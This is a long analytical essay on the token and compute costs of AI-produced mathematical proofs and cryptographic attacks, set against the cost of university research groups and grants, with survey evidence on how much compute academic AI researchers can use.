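In October, OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 research problems and solved or advanced 372 of them, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). That is a success rate of 9.3%. If each attempt cost between $100 and $1,000, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,750 per success.

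"Solved or advanced" is a generous definition of success. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. If only the roughly 234 full solutions count, the success rate falls to 5.9% and the cost per success rises to between $1,700 and $17,000.

These figures assume that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, but the three hours are an average for the published results. If a success costs *s* and a failure costs *f*, the formula becomes:

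expected cost per success = *s* + *f* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

At a success rate of 9.3%, the second term is 9.75 × *f*, so nearly all the money is spent on failures. An agent that finds a proof can stop, while one that doesn't may continue until it reaches its limit. If so, *f* is larger than *s* and the true cost is higher than the estimate. If the model instead stopped early on hopeless problems, the true cost is lower. OpenAI published the number of problems it attempted, but the three-hour average doesn't show how long the failures ran.

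The same calculation raises the estimated cost of a result from AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which a language model proposes formal proofs and the Lean program checks them. Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran it on 353 open questions from the collection left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved nine, or about one in 39. They reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 for each problem tried, that is about $11,800 per solution and $106,000 for the whole project, which is close to the price of the HAWK attack.

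The lower figure is more common because researchers in this field often report costs only for successful attempts. *h1* (2026), a paper on another automated theorem prover, follows Tsoukalas and colleagues in this so that readers can compare the two systems. Failed attempts lower the reported success rate but aren't counted in the average cost. On Erdős problem 125, one of the six in that comparison, every attempt by h1 hit Lean's time limit. Those attempts used compute, but the problem has no reported cost because none succeeded.

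Some developers include failed attempts in the costs they report. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that takes a statement written in Lean and tries to return a proof, using an open-weight model on the Vista supercomputer. Token charges, including those for every failed attempt, came to $0.17 per problem on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition. The cost is low partly because competition problems have known solutions and are much easier than open research questions.

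A success rate also depends on who chose the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9.3% with the 45% that OpenAI had announced earlier. At 45%, a success takes 2.2 attempts on average, so if the cost per attempt were the same, each success would cost about a fifth as much. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the choice of problems.

For the same reason, the formula works for a large collection of problems but not for any particular one. The October figures suggest that someone who tries 100 similar problems will solve or advance about nine. They don't imply that 11 attempts at the same problem will probably solve it, because some problems may be within the model's reach on most attempts and others on none. A mathematician who cares about one conjecture might get a result for a few hundred dollars, or spend any amount without getting one.

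### What the published figures leave out

Most of these figures leave out input tokens, which can be a large part of the cost of running agents. OpenAI gave only output tokens for Navier–Stokes. The 130 billion output tokens would cost $5.2 million at the newer GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million. Cached input tokens for that model cost $0.40 per million. Suppose each request contained 80,000 tokens of earlier text, about the average in Steinberger's month with 100 coding agents, and all of it was cached. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens per request, it would have processed 10.4 trillion input tokens, adding $4.2 million. If it wrote 10,000 tokens per request, the input would have added only about $420,000. Uncached input would have cost 20 times as much per token.

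The AES attack may show the same effect. Anthropic reports that it used 1 billion output tokens and cost about $100,000. That is $100 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Fable 5.2. Input tokens and a higher price for Mythos Preview may each explain part of the difference.

Staff time can also be a large part of the cost. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. At the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues assumed for each staff member at AI companies, the researchers' time would cost about $50,000, or half the token bill. That excludes the time spent building the software that ran the agents. The researchers were not cryptographers and had to learn much of the field first, so an expert might have been faster. Checking the HAWK attack took less work because the researchers could run it and see that it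 succeeded.

The amounts in the table exclude the cost of training the model. Customers contribute to that cost through the API price, but a lab's estimate of its own running costs leaves it out. OpenAI started training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on August 28 and was still training it when the proof appeared. During the project, OpenAI switched its agents to a more fully trained version of the model. The training cost is not public. OpenAI's final training runs in 2026 may have cost about $2.5 billion in total, a rough estimate based on the company's planned spending. The $15 million for inference would be 0.6% of that.

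Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced on November 20 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, but even the cost of inference is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that he has not disclosed how much of the company's compute he used. The title's claim is plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can test it without that figure.

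The length of the proof gives some idea of the minimum cost. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), and independent mathematicians have since confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. If a model wrote every line, at a guess of 15 tokens each, writing out the proof once took about 255 million tokens, or $10,000 at Fable 5.2's output price. The search for the proof and the failed drafts cost extra, and could have raised the total slightly or a thousandfold.

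### Why the bill is hard to predict

A grant application has to state costs in advance, but the cost of solving an open problem depends partly on luck. Suppose a group works through problems like those OpenAI tried in October, stopping after the first success. It would need 10.75 attempts on average, but there would be a 34% chance that its first 11 attempts all failed. To be 90% sure of at least one success, it would have to budget for 24 attempts, which would cost between $2,400 and $24,000 at $100 to $1,000 each.

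The cost of a single attempt varies too. In Anthropic's work on HAWK, two agents examined the idea that led to the attack. One rejected it as infeasible, and the other found a way to make it work. If both had rejected it, the search might have gone on for days or ended without a result. In the work on AES, the first runs produced only claims that such a thoroughly studied cipher had no easy weaknesses left. The same model produced useful work only after a researcher's prompting and a rewritten set-up that told the agents to look for new ideas.

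An agent's turns become more expensive as its transcript grows. In *Eureka*'s long runs, the transcript grew about tenfold and the cost of each turn about threefold, so an agent that needs twice as many turns as expected will cost more than twice as much.

A budget cap makes the cost of an attempt predictable, but it can also end an attempt that would have succeeded. *h1* gave each attempt a fixed dollar budget and varied it to measure how much a larger budget improved the success rate. *Numina Fuse* (2026), which describes a tool for turning mathematics into Lean, reports an experiment that capped turns and time instead of money. Each model had one attempt at each of 52 lemmas (intermediate steps in larger proofs), with at most 80 turns and 30 minutes per attempt.

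The model with the lower list price is not always cheaper to use, because models differ in how much they write before they reach an answer. Comparing the total bill for the same tasks, as *Numina Fuse* does, is therefore more informative. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, so it costs more to use if it needs more than four times as many tokens. Differences of that size can occur even within one model. Willison's pelican drawing cost more than seven times as much at "max" effort as at "high".

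A model that is cheaper per attempt can also cost more per success because it fails more often. Suppose one model costs $100 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, while another costs $25 and succeeds 2% of the time. Each success costs $1,000 on average with the first model and $1,250 with the second. Tsoukalas and colleagues found a similar pattern in the software around the model when they compared the full AlphaProof Nexus system with a basic loop in which a model writes a proof, Lean checks it and the model tries again. According to *Eureka*, the basic loop solved the same nine problems as the full system but cost more on the hardest ones. On easier problems, all the tested versions had high success rates, according to *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, so the simple version was good enough. A group that picks the cheapest option after a pilot study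 on easy problems may therefore choose the wrong one for the hard problem it cares about.

Subscriptions make costs even harder to judge, because heavy users get far more compute than the same money would buy through the API. ChatGPT Pro cost $200 a month at launch, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* (2024), and premium plans still commonly cost that much in June 2026. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of Pro thinking are worth $100 to $1,000 at API prices. A subscriber who used three hours a day would therefore get $3,000 to $30,000 worth of compute a month, while paying less than $7 per session. Providers can afford this if most subscribers use much less than they have paid for.

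Agents that run all day strain that arrangement because they keep working after the subscriber stops. *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that always-on assistants will be costly for OpenAI. Providers protect themselves with usage limits. In TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, a subscriber to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan describes using up a quarter of the allowance in seven minutes. A pilot project that fits within a $200 subscription could cost thousands of dollars a month once it outgrows the plan's limits and has to run at API prices.

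## How many years of a research group would the same money pay for?

Universities spend most of their research money on people, so a token bill is easier to judge when converted into salaries. A convenient unit is the group-year, the cost of keeping a small research group going for a year:

group-years = cost of the result ÷ yearly cost of the group

In the United States and Germany, a small theory group costs about $200,000 a year and a small experimental or machine-learning group about $600,000, not counting the professor's salary. At those rates, $2,000 pays for one to four days of a group's work, $100,000 for two to six months, and $15 million for 25 to 75 years.

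### What a group costs

German costs are easier to establish because German funders and universities publish what a post costs the employer, including social insurance. The University of Münster's *Personnel Cost Rates for IMF Projects* lists a doctoral student on the usual 65% contract at €53,500 in the first year, €59,000 in the second and €60,000 in the third, an average of €57,500. *Beantragung von Personalmitteln*, an applicant guide from the private foundation VolkswagenStiftung, allows €90,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher.

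Research projects also have overhead, or indirect costs, such as buildings, heating and accounting, that are shared across projects. The DFG, Germany's main public research funder, adds 22% for these costs. With overhead included, and at $1.15 to the euro, a doctoral student costs about $81,000 a year and a postdoc about $126,000.

In the United States, universities negotiate their own overhead rates with the government, and pay varies widely. A low starting point is the stipend that the National Institutes of Health pays its trainees. For 2026 it is $29,364 for doctoral students and at least $63,480 for postdocs, as UCLA tells its researchers. Suppose that benefits add 10% for the student and 25% for the postdoc, that tuition is $20,000, and that the university charges 50% overhead on everything except tuition:

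- Doctoral student: $29,364 × 1.10 × 1.5 + $20,000 ≈ $68,000
- Postdoc: $63,480 × 1.25 × 1.5 ≈ $119,000

These assumptions are on the modest side. At a university with a $50,000 stipend and $50,000 tuition, the same student would cost $132,500.

The table shows the cost of two groups on this basis. The theory group has one doctoral student, one postdoc and 10,000 euros or dollars for travel and small purchases. The larger group has three doctoral students, two postdocs and 100,000 euros or dollars for materials, equipment or computing.

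| Yearly cost, with overhead | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | $81,000 | $68,000 |
| Postdoc | $126,000 | $119,000 |
| Small theory group | $221,000 | $202,000 |
| Small experimental or machine-learning group | $635,000 | $593,000 |

The American and German figures are closer than the two countries' overhead rates suggest, because German employers pay more for a doctoral student. The White House's budget request for 2027 again includes a 15% cap on overhead, which Congress rejected the year before, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026). A 15% rate would lower the cost of the American theory group to about $160,000, but mainly by shifting expenses such as heating to the university.

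Neither column includes the professor's salary. VolkswagenStiftung allows €110,000 to €130,000 a year for a substitute professor, depending on rank. With overhead, €120,000 comes to about $170,000, nearly as much as the rest of the theory group costs. American grants cover little of a professor's salary, since the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays senior researchers for at most two months a year, according to University at Albany's *Project Management*.

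### What a grant pays

Most groups rely on several grants, and a single grant often covers only part of a group's budget. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) estimates that the agency's median research grant in 2025 was worth $154,200 a year and the average $192,400 a year, for three years.

In computer science, NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025) lists typical project budgets of $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years, with a maximum total of $1 million. A typical grant pays for the small theory group, or about a third of the machine-learning group.

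Mathematics gets less money. NSF's *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs (MPS MathSci)* (2026) offers $200 million for 400 to 600 awards, an average of $333,000 to $500,000 each. Spread over three years, this is $111,000 to $167,000 a year, too little for even one doctoral student and one postdoc. The average is only a rough guide to an ordinary grant, because the same money pays for small conferences and large training programmes. Many American mathematics students support themselves by teaching, and NSF supports only about 4% of the country's graduate students in science and engineering.

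The European Research Council (ERC) funds individual researchers in any field. ERC (2026) sets the basic maximum over five years at €1.5 million for a Starting Grant, €2 million for a Consolidator Grant and €2.5 million for an Advanced Grant, including a flat 25% for overhead. The budget for the 2027 Starting Grants is €594 million for an estimated 373 grants, according to the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*. That averages €1.59 million per grant, which is above the basic maximum because applicants can ask for extra money for special needs. A Starting Grant at the basic maximum is worth $345,000 a year, more than twice NSF's median.

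### The conversion

The three sums correspond to real cases. OpenAI gave $2,000 as the token cost of its ten results in August, $100,000 is what Anthropic's attack on HAWK cost, and $15 million is the customer price of the whole effort that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. For the theory group, the arithmetic is:

- $2,000 ÷ $200,000 = 0.01 years, or about four days
- $100,000 ÷ $200,000 = 0.5 years
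- $15,000,000 ÷ $200,000 = 75 years

| What the money would otherwise pay for | Cost per year | $2,000 | $100,000 | $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF mathematics award, low estimate | $111,000 | 7 days | 11 months | 135 years |
| NSF research grant, median | $154,200 | 5 days | 8 months | 97 years |
| Small theory group | $200,000 | 4 days | 6 months | 75 years |
| ERC Starting Grant | $345,000 | 2 days | 3½ months | 43 years |
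| Small experimental or machine-learning group | $600,000 | 1 day | 2 months | 25 years |
| The same group, with its professor | $770,000 | 1 day | 6 to 7 weeks | 19 years |

The answer varies by a factor of seven depending on the group chosen. It could vary more by country, because tokens cost about the same in dollars everywhere while the cost of employing a researcher differs. In a country where salaries and other costs are a quarter of the German or American level, the theory group costs $50,000 a year. The $100,000 attempt would then equal two years of its budget, and the $15 million effort would equal 300 years.

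Overhead matters on both sides of the comparison. If an American group charges $100,000 of API use to a grant at a 50% overhead rate, the total is $150,000, which would fund the theory group for nine months instead of six. The ERC's flat rate would add $25,000, or nothing if the group paid for the tokens through a subcontract or an internal university invoice, because the ERC excludes those costs from its overhead calculation.

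A single group's budget is probably the wrong scale for $15 million. That is the maximum for a project in Expeditions in Computing, an NSF programme that funds two to four large teams per competition for up to seven years each. It is also about what a research-intensive American university typically spends on computing research in a year, except in the states that NSF classes as needing help to compete for grants. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) found a median of $14.9 million in 2024 for universities outside those states and $6.1 million for universities in them.

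According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026), Harvard is considering spending about $25 million on a cluster about the size of the one at its Kempner Institute, which has roughly 1,100 chips. The purchase could roughly double the university's AI computing capacity. OpenAI's effort would have cost a customer 60% of that $25 million in under a week, while Harvard would keep the chips it bought.

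### Is it a fair comparison?

A year of a research group and a token bill buy different things. If a doctorate takes four years, 75 years of the theory group would produce about 19 people with doctorates, 75 years of postdoctoral training, and a long list of papers, many on questions that nobody had thought of at the start. NSF's measures of success in mathematics include the number of students and postdocs supported as well as publications. The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced a proof, but the $15 million doesn't include the salaries of the generations of mathematicians whose work led to the question.

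But I know of no reason to expect that 75 group-years would have settled Navier–Stokes, so we can't tell from the conversion which is the cheaper way to get a proof.

Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without success. But the philosopher Coelho Mollo (2026) suspects that nobody had ever spent several million dollars on a team hired solely to solve one Millennium problem. If he is right, nobody knows what people could have done with the same budget.

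The $15 million is also the price a customer would pay. On the earlier estimate from Anthropic's accounts, the whole effort cost OpenAI less than $8.7 million, and the Navier–Stokes part less than $3.8 million. That $3.8 million would fund the theory group for 19 years or the machine-learning group for six. A university, however, would have to pay the customer price rather than OpenAI's cost.

Token prices may fall, but salaries rarely do, so the same effort may later equal fewer years of a research group. If token prices fell tenfold, the $15 million effort would cost as much as seven and a half years of the theory group. They would have to fall 75-fold for it to cost as much as one year. A group that waits could therefore save a great deal of money, but someone else might get the result first.

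Even after these adjustments, one group could not afford the largest sum. Even $3.8 million is more than the basic maximum of an ERC Advanced Grant, about $2.9 million over five years. The smallest sum is still modest. Allowing for failed attempts, OpenAI's October results cost very roughly $1,100 to $10,750 per success, which is what the theory group costs for two to 20 days. A postdoc costs about $2,300 a week, so at the lower end of that range, a week spent reading the model's output would cost more than producing it.

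The adjustments matter most for a sum of $100,000. The machine-learning group could free up that much by giving up a year's spending on materials and computing. The theory group would have to go without its postdoc for ten months to fund an attempt that might fail.

### Why affordable sums can be out of reach

A research group can have $100,000 in its accounts and still be unable to spend it on tokens, because most of it is already committed to paying people. Grant applicants also have to set their budgets long before they know what they will need. The deadline for the ERC's 2027 Starting Grants was October 14, 2026, five weeks after OpenAI briefed reporters on Navier–Stokes. Applicants had to guess what using AI would cost, and what it would be useful for, until about 2032.

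Applicants who plan for a large bill can ask the ERC for up to €1 million more. EU-Büro's *Factsheet ERC 2027* lists major equipment and access to large facilities as examples of uses for this extra money, and the ERC accepts any category of cost that the project needs and the proposal justifies. NSF's computer science programme, by contrast, discourages budgets above $300,000 in any one year. A $100,000 token bill would take 40% to 67% of a typical project's annual budget before overhead.

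The application may also fail. NSF funded about 18% of research proposals in 2025 and expects to fund 7% under the White House's budget request for 2027. Zhang (2026) reported that by September 2026 NSF had issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years. Computing grants fell by a similar proportion, from an average of 838 to 474 at the same point in the year, according to AAU, an association of research universities. Allen and Taufer point out that overhead payments don't reimburse the time researchers spend on unsuccessful proposals.

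A group that wins a grant may still be restricted in how it pays for AI. NSF's mathematics programme encourages applicants to use AI where scientifically justified, but universities decide which invoices they will charge to a grant. In *Guidance on Token Purchases or Subscriptions for Large Language Models*, Zumbach and McGuire (2025) told researchers at the University of Iowa that subscriptions and bulk purchases of tokens count as prepayments, and that they may not use grant funds for either. The guidance recommended paying as you go instead.

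Under a federal grant, the university usually spends its own money first and claims it back after checking each expense, as Truman State University's *Policies & Procedures* describes. Unused credits are therefore hard to present as a cost of the research. Subscriptions are also hard to charge to a grant, because a researcher may use one for several projects and for teaching. *Expense Categories to Watch*, from the University of California division UC ANR, treats subscriptions in general as overhead for this reason.

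Iowa's rule therefore allows tokens but excludes the cheapest way of buying them. A heavy user of a $200 subscription may get thousands of dollars' worth of compute a month, while a researcher without one pays the API price for every token. We can't tell from one university's memo how common such rules are, and other universities have different arrangements. At the University of Pittsburgh, staff and students can charge model use to a departmental account with approval from the person responsible for it, according to the university's *Approving Pitt AI Connect Funding*.

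That helps only if the department has the money. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which 85% of academic AI researchers reported having no budget for cloud computing, and theorists have had even less reason to ask for one. After salaries, tuition and overhead, the small theory group priced above has $10,000 left for travel and small purchases. A $2,000 token bill would take a fifth of that, which might otherwise pay for the doctoral student's only conference of the year.

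## How much compute do academics have, and does the shortage hold them back?

A typical academic AI researcher can use about four chips at a time, while OpenAI has the equivalent of more than a million H100s. Whether the shortage holds academics back depends on what they want to study, and the evidence on this is weaker than the evidence on how much compute each side has.

### What a typical researcher can use

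*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Of these, 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Most relied on university-owned machines and could typically use one to eight chips for a few days at a time. Only 10% had access to H100s, Nvidia's newest data-centre chip at the time. For 41%, the university's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of model they can train. One respondent described waiting two to three days for chips to become available.

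Fifty people recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth are a small sample, and those unhappy with their cluster may have been more likely to reply. But two much larger studies of published papers found similar numbers. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, all about foundation models (large pretrained models that other people can adapt). Among papers that gave a number, the median was four chips. A few papers used far more, which raised the mean to 46.

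*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,921 papers from three conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Of the papers from 2025 that reported how many chips they used, 36% used one or two and 12% used nine or more.

These counts are imperfect. Both studies include papers from companies, which tend to have more hardware. Hao and colleagues also asked authors how many chips they had used, and in 46% of the 140 papers they could compare, the number was higher than the paper reported. Many authors had run experiments that never made it into the paper.

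Academics have much better chips and far more compute than they did five years ago, but they are still falling further behind frontier labs. Chen and colleagues found that the median paper's hardware could perform 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion, the equivalent of four A100s, in 2025. That is growth of about 1.7 times a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows four to five times a year. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, since one is for hardware speed and the other for total computation used in training, but the difference between them is large.

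### The largest university clusters

In November 2025, the University of Texas at Austin said it had the most AI computing power in academia, with more than 5,000 advanced chips (UT Austin News, *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*, 2025). More than 4,000 were for Horizon, a national supercomputer that researchers at other universities will also use. The university reserves over 1,000 for its own Center for Generative AI. The computing centre behind Horizon has a four-year, $457 million grant from NSF (Axios, *University of Texas beefs up supercomputing*, 2025).

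Other well-equipped universities have much less. An expansion brings Harvard's Kempner Institute to 1,144 chips, 808 of them H100s or the closely related H200s. The University of Florida (2025) installed 504 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a supercomputer with nearly 7,000 users. VISION, at Texas A&M University, ranked 66th on the June 2026 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, the highest of any American academic machine, according to the university's *Texas A&M supercomputer named most powerful among US universities* (2026).

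People often summarise the gap by saying that companies have over 1,000 times more compute than universities. The figure comes from *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The brief doesn't show how the figure was calculated. It is most likely based on the brief's comparison of Princeton, which announced a purchase of 300 H100s in 2024, with Meta, which announced 350,000 in the same week, a ratio of 1,167. Other pairs of figures in the brief give quite different ratios. xAI's 100,000-chip cluster was 167 times the size of Austin's planned purchase of 600 chips, while Microsoft's target of 1.8 million chips was 6,000 times Princeton's purchase.

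So the claim appears to compare one rich university's purchase with that of one of the world's largest buyers, and it still holds for that comparison. OpenAI had an estimated 1.3 million to 2.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is 1,100 to 1,900 times what the Kempner Institute has, even if each of the institute's chips counts as a full H100. The ratio for Austin is only about 120 to 200, if one Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s and Horizon counts as Austin's. The ratio for most universities is far higher than 1,000.

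None of these ratios measures how much compute an individual researcher can use, because labs need much of their compute for customers and their researchers have to share the rest. Fortune (2026) reported that the chip shortage affected even Nvidia's research teams.

### Rich and poor institutions

One professor in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey taught at an American liberal arts college that had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming chips. Austin has over 1,000 times as many chips, and much faster ones, so the gap within academia is about as wide as the one Klyman and colleagues described between companies and universities.

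*An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found computing clusters at 55 of 64 universities but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences, which focus more on teaching and practical work. Researchers can't always use their institution's cluster. Of the 87 clusters in the study, 10 serve only particular research groups, and another 12 generally require a proposal that passes peer review.

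American research money has become more concentrated too. Allen and Taufer report that in the latest year, research spending at the 90th percentile of doctorate-granting computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while it barely changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles. Researchers across the country can use shared national computers, but research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023.

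Differences between countries are harder to measure. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 chips per 1,000 active users at Australian institutions. Florida's new Blackwells amount to 72 per 1,000, but each is much faster than the A100s and older chips common in Australia. The differences are clearer at the extremes. A respondent in Oman told Khandelwal and colleagues that chips were hard to find in the Middle East, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s through a national initiative.

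### Who builds models, and which ones scientists use

Universities have almost stopped producing notable AI models on their own. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Industry produced 87, universities and companies together produced five, universities alone produced one, and two came from elsewhere. Klyman and colleagues note that academia led the count until 2014 and still produced 15 notable models in 2023, compared with industry's 51.

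Epoch AI compiles the list by hand, choosing models that advance the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. The first criterion favours expensive models, and a university gets no credit on the list when a company later uses its idea. The chapter counts 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, but Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter gives 59 and 35. A correction of that size could double or triple academia's count without changing the overall picture.

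Most scientists want to use a model rather than build one. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues collected 522,248 papers that cite at least one of 1,629 foundation models. They used language models to classify whether each paper only mentioned the model, used it, or customised it, and corrected for classification errors. In 2024, about 1.5% of all scientific publications used or customised a foundation model.

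The models that scientists used were old and small. On average, they were 3.3 years old in linguistics and chemistry, and 6.0 years old in physics. In 2024, nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted had fewer than a billion parameters, compared with just over a quarter of newly built models. The average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average model in scientific use. In 2015, by contrast, the average model in scientific use was 5.4 times larger than the average new one.

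Trišović and colleagues suggest that scientists avoid large models because of their cost and technical difficulty. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and some of the gap exists because scientists use different kinds of models from the ones developers mostly build. Vision models make up 62% of scientific use but only 18% of the models that developers build. A biologist who counts cells in microscope images may have no use for a language model with a trillion parameters. Publishing delays also make every model look older than it was when the scientist chose it. The data end in 2024 and miss anyone who used a chatbot without citing it, so the lag may be quite different now that access to a frontier model costs $20 a month.

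### What researchers said in 2022

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey on whether compute limits AI research, but the data are now dated. The team carried out the survey at Georgetown University in spring and summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They contacted people in the United States who had published at leading AI venues or worked on AI in industry. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, and two-thirds of the complete ones came from academics.

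Most respondents did not see compute as their main problem. For their most significant recent project, 90% rated talent or specialised knowledge as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Academics reported spending less on compute than people in industry, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many chip-hours they used.

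The team wrote on the website AIhub that many of these findings surprised them, because they had expected researchers to put compute first. Some answers still suggest a shortage. About three-quarters of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. Academics were more likely than people in industry to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about it, and were more likely than others to say they would spend extra money on it.

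The survey has two weaknesses besides its age. The respondents were less than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people whose addresses the team had collected. More importantly, people usually plan projects they have the means to carry out. A professor with eight chips never plans to train a frontier model, so she has no such plan to abandon. The survey is good evidence that most AI research in 2022 needed people and data more than chips, but it doesn't measure how much research was never planned for lack of chips.

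Khandelwal and colleagues found more dissatisfaction two years later. Two-thirds of their respondents rated their satisfaction with their clusters three out of five or lower, and most wanted to run more expensive experiments. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because Khandelwal and colleagues didn't ask whether respondents would rather have the chips or another colleague.

### Do papers with more compute do better?

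Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of chips used for a paper and its number of citations. The correlation was stronger for total processing power. At ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences they studied that publishes its rejections, rejected papers had used fewer chips on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

The study concludes that more chips do not inherently lead to more impact, and that access to more computing power makes publication at a top venue more likely. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the data can't resolve the tension because only about 17% of the papers reported how many chips were used.

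Chen and colleagues had better data, although they too could use only the 38.5% of papers that named the chip and said how many were used. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of the total, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others, but most of the highly cited papers came from outside this group.

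They then compared papers on the same topic from the same year, controlling for conference and team size. Ten times the computing power was associated with a citation rank only 3.5 percentile points higher, and computing power explained less than half a percentage point of the variation in citation rank. Among papers with enough data, the estimate fell from 3.1 to 2.7 points when they also controlled for the authors' previous citations, experience and institutions.

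Trišović and colleagues found a similar pattern for the size of the models that scientists use. Since 2020, papers that used a model with ten times as many parameters received about 1.2 times as many citations. This comparison controls for field and year, but not for the author's reputation or funding.

These correlations don't show that more compute causes more citations. Famous groups attract both grants and readers, which would make compute look more useful than it is. But researchers with few chips choose questions that need few chips and can do excellent work on them, which might make compute look less useful than it is.

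The studies also compare only papers that were written, and few of those used more than a few dozen chips. The results therefore mainly show what happens when a group goes from, say, four chips to 40, and over that range more hardware seems to bring little extra recognition. A group that goes from four chips to 40,000 could ask entirely different questions, but the studies miss experiments that nobody could afford to run, because those produced no papers to cite.

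### The case that the shortage does harm

The most direct evidence of harm is that academics avoid experiments they consider important. Khandelwal and colleagues say that research groups often decide against controlled experiments that involve pretraining. Only 17% of their survey respondents pretrained any models, even ones with fewer than a billion parameters.

Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. When CLIP came out in 2021, researchers attributed much of its success to its contrastive loss, a training method that rewards the model for matching each image to its caption. More careful experiments later showed that this method mattered less than researchers had thought. By their count, that took three years, during which much of the field built on the original explanation. Researchers might have found the mistake sooner if more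 groups had had the means to pretrain such a model. This is only one case, but the same thing could happen with any claim about why a large model works.

A shortage of compute could also narrow the range of topics that academics study. Chen and colleagues found that papers on agents, code models and language modelling used the most computing power, much more than papers on syntax or sentiment analysis. In Hao and colleagues' collection, only 13% of papers dealt with pretraining, while 49% dealt with running finished models. Academics may be avoiding pretraining because they can't afford it, or they may find finished models more interesting. If they do leave expensive topics to companies, the companies gain more say over which questions get asked.

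Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities had increased their presence at AI conferences since 2012, when deep learning took off, while lower-ranked universities had lost ground. They attributed the split to unequal access to compute, so by their account the shortage was doing harm long before any model cost $100 million to train.

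Researchers may also leave universities for better hardware. According to Klyman and colleagues, new AI PhDs were equally likely to go into academia or industry in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70% were choosing industry. They argue that compute is part of the reason. Pay is another obvious reason. By their figures, an average computer science professor in the United States earned $113,000 a year, while an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta earned $335,000. However, CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the 2022 survey, reported that most academics did not name compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry.

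The movement into industry may have reversed. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia, according to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of Stanford's index. Two years of data are too few to establish a trend, but they don't fit the idea that a lack of chips is driving everyone out of academia.

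Academics could get around the shortage by working with companies. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, found less of this than they expected. They collected about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and calculated how many would have both academic and industry authors if people chose their co-authors at random. Leaving aside authors whose employer is unclear, suppose that a fraction *p* of authors are academics and the remaining fraction *q* work in industry. The chance that a paper with *k* authors includes both is then:

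1 − *p*ᵏ − *q*ᵏ

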